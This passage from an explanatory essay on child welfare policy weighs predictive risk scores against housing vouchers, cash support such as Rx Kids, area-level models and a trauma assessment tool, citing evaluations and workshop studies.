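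Some local results are better. Chapin Hall's *CT Housing & Child Welfare Demonstration* (2019) reports 20 to 30 percent fewer removals in Connecticut, which had one of the five sites, and one version of the programme cost about the same as usual services. CrimeSolutions' *Family Unification Program* describes a randomised trial in Chicago that offered vouchers to families with inadequate housing. Their children entered foster care more slowly over three years than children in the control group.

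California's housing programme increased reunification, but families whose children were still at home when it began had higher rates of later placement, according to California Policy Lab's *Bringing Families Home Program Evaluation Policy Brief* (2024). This may be because case managers visited more often and saw more to worry about, or because the programme attracted families with more serious problems.

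Housing thus seems to help more with bringing children home than with preventing their removal. A parent who has finished drug treatment may need only a flat to get a child back, whereas a family close to losing a child often has several problems at once.

Getting the help to families is also hard. According to CICM's *Scaling up housing services within the child welfare system*, about one in six families involved with child welfare has housing problems, and demand for vouchers exceeds supply. Urban Institute's *Evaluation of the Family Unification Program* (2020) reports that in a later six-site trial of the type of voucher used in Chicago, only 269 of the 423 families assigned to the voucher group received the treatment. Local housing authorities may turn away a family with a recent felony or unpaid debts to the authority, so a structural remedy can also sort families by their records.

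### Where could agencies point the data instead?

Critics have suggested other uses for the records behind risk scores. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents who had been through the system. They explained how predictive models work, asked about their pros and cons, and had everyone write down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system. Unlike most earlier studies, they also asked whether agencies should use the models at all. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Two child welfare professionals wanted to abolish the agencies but keep the tools.

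The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and a parents' organisation, and only a couple of participants had been in foster care or adopted. The workshops are therefore more useful for gathering ideas than for measuring public opinion. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use predictive models, but a sample of 35 self-selected people is too limited to establish that.

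One participant suggested finding the three postal districts with the most child protection cases and getting large local companies to create well-paid jobs there. This is a simple area model, and a fuller one might use rents, evictions and wages to estimate where reports will rise next. It would need accurate addresses, a count of all the children in each area and, above all, a department that controls housing or jobs and reads the results. A table of cities would have been enough to identify Flint, where the investigation rate for infants was twice the state's. Every expectant mother in Flint qualified for the money, so taking it did not mark anyone as a suspect parent.

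Area models can fail in several ways. Suppose one neighbourhood has 2,000 children, of whom callers report 5 percent, and the rest of the city has 18,000, of whom callers report 3 percent. A programme confined to that neighbourhood would miss 540 of the 640 reported children, while 95 percent of the children it covered would have had no report. If the programme employs people who must report suspected neglect, reports may also rise and seem to confirm the model. Area models can also stigmatise residents. A parent in the workshops objected to being judged a bad mother because of where she lived, and several participants wanted postal districts kept out of family scores. A map made for job creation could be reused in such a score or by the police. Participants therefore wanted strict rules on reuse, and Stapleton and colleagues point to model laws that require elected representatives to approve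 government surveillance technology.

### Following a case instead of forecasting it

The trauma tool that Saxena and Guha praise works on single families but does not predict anything. Its name, 7ei, stands for "seven essential ingredients". A team discusses a case and scores it in seven areas:

- what the child has been through
- how it affects the child
- whether carers understand the link between the trauma and the child's behaviour
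- what triggers severe distress
- the child's relationships
- the child's sense of identity and purpose
- the carers' capacity and support

Supervisors then watch how the scores change. If a child's ability to cope with triggers gets worse, for example, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do next. The same team might learn from a risk score that a child has a 40 percent chance of some future event, but not whether last month's therapy is helping.

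The agency had to train its staff in trauma, pay for specialist supervision and hold regular meetings where experienced colleagues helped new caseworkers. It also trained one member of each team to do the scoring so that the others could talk freely. An agency that adopted the form without this support would probably only add to its paperwork. Even with the support, the tool could not help when a district attorney opposed a child's return because of a parent's criminal past. A programme director also said that newly graduated social workers often lacked the experience to draw useful information from a home visit.

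The evidence for better outcomes comes from 80 observed meetings and 20 interviews with staff, without a comparison group. The seven areas do not include rent or income. The tool may help an agency understand a child better, but it does not address the complaint that agencies overlook structural causes.

### Letting parents assess the agency

Workshop participants also wanted to use the data to judge agencies. One director of a private agency, herself a former foster child, said six open cases on a family's file meant six times when "we weren't helpful to a family". Others suggested collecting the strategies of parents who had successfully fought an agency, or helping parents' advocates check an agency's claims.

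Such tools need data that agencies control. The agency that Saxena and Guha studied could not even download its own cases from the state's system to examine its work. Moon and colleagues propose using casenotes to study how the system operates, but casenotes record only the caseworkers' side.

A fair comparison of agencies also needs something very like a risk model. Suppose agency A reunites 60 percent of its families and agency B reunites 70 percent, while agencies elsewhere reunite 50 percent of families like A's and 75 percent of families like B's. A is then doing more good than B, despite its lower rate. To work out those expected rates, an analyst has to predict outcomes from the families' characteristics. The choice of measure also matters, because an agency judged only on how few children it removes has a reason to leave some children in danger.

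### The child on the phone today

Supporters of risk scores can reply that none of this helps a screener who has to decide about one child before the end of a shift. A workshop participant who licensed services for a public agency similarly said that larger reforms take time and that models could improve daily decisions "in the meantime".

Income can work faster than this reply suggests. *Short-Term Effects of Tax Credits on Rates of Child Maltreatment Reports* (Kovski, Hill and colleagues, 2022) linked weekly refund data to reports from 48 states and the District of Columbia, and found lower rates of reports shortly after the payments. In Flint the difference appeared within the babies' first six months. But the reply is right about the screening decision. Even with the programme, Michigan investigated allegations about 165 of the 1,065 babies born in Flint in 2024. A monthly payment to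 everyone does not help a screener decide which baby needs a visit tonight, although even a good ranking of those babies would not make housing cheaper for their mothers.

### Do the two compete for money and staff?

Risk models cost much less than income support. The AFST's developers received more than $1 million, according to Stapleton and colleagues. Rx Kids, at $7,500 per baby, costs roughly $8 million for a year's births in Flint alone. The federal housing department funds the vouchers, the credits are paid through the tax system, and public and private donors share the cost of Rx Kids, so a county that scrapped its risk model could not simply draw on those budgets.

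Competition for staff is more direct. Someone has to identify families for vouchers, help them apply and find them a landlord, and the trauma tool takes hours of experienced workers' time. If a default such as Allegheny's sends more investigators to high-scoring homes, those workers have less time for anything else, although the Colorado tool did not increase investigations. Analysts who can link records are scarce too, and a county has to choose whether they maintain a risk score or find out if its rent assistance works. Rittenhouse's study shows what analysts can do on the second task with the same kind of linked records.

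Income support can also relieve the shortage. The researchers estimate that Rx Kids prevented investigations of 57 babies in its first year, which left investigators more time for the 165 babies who were still investigated.
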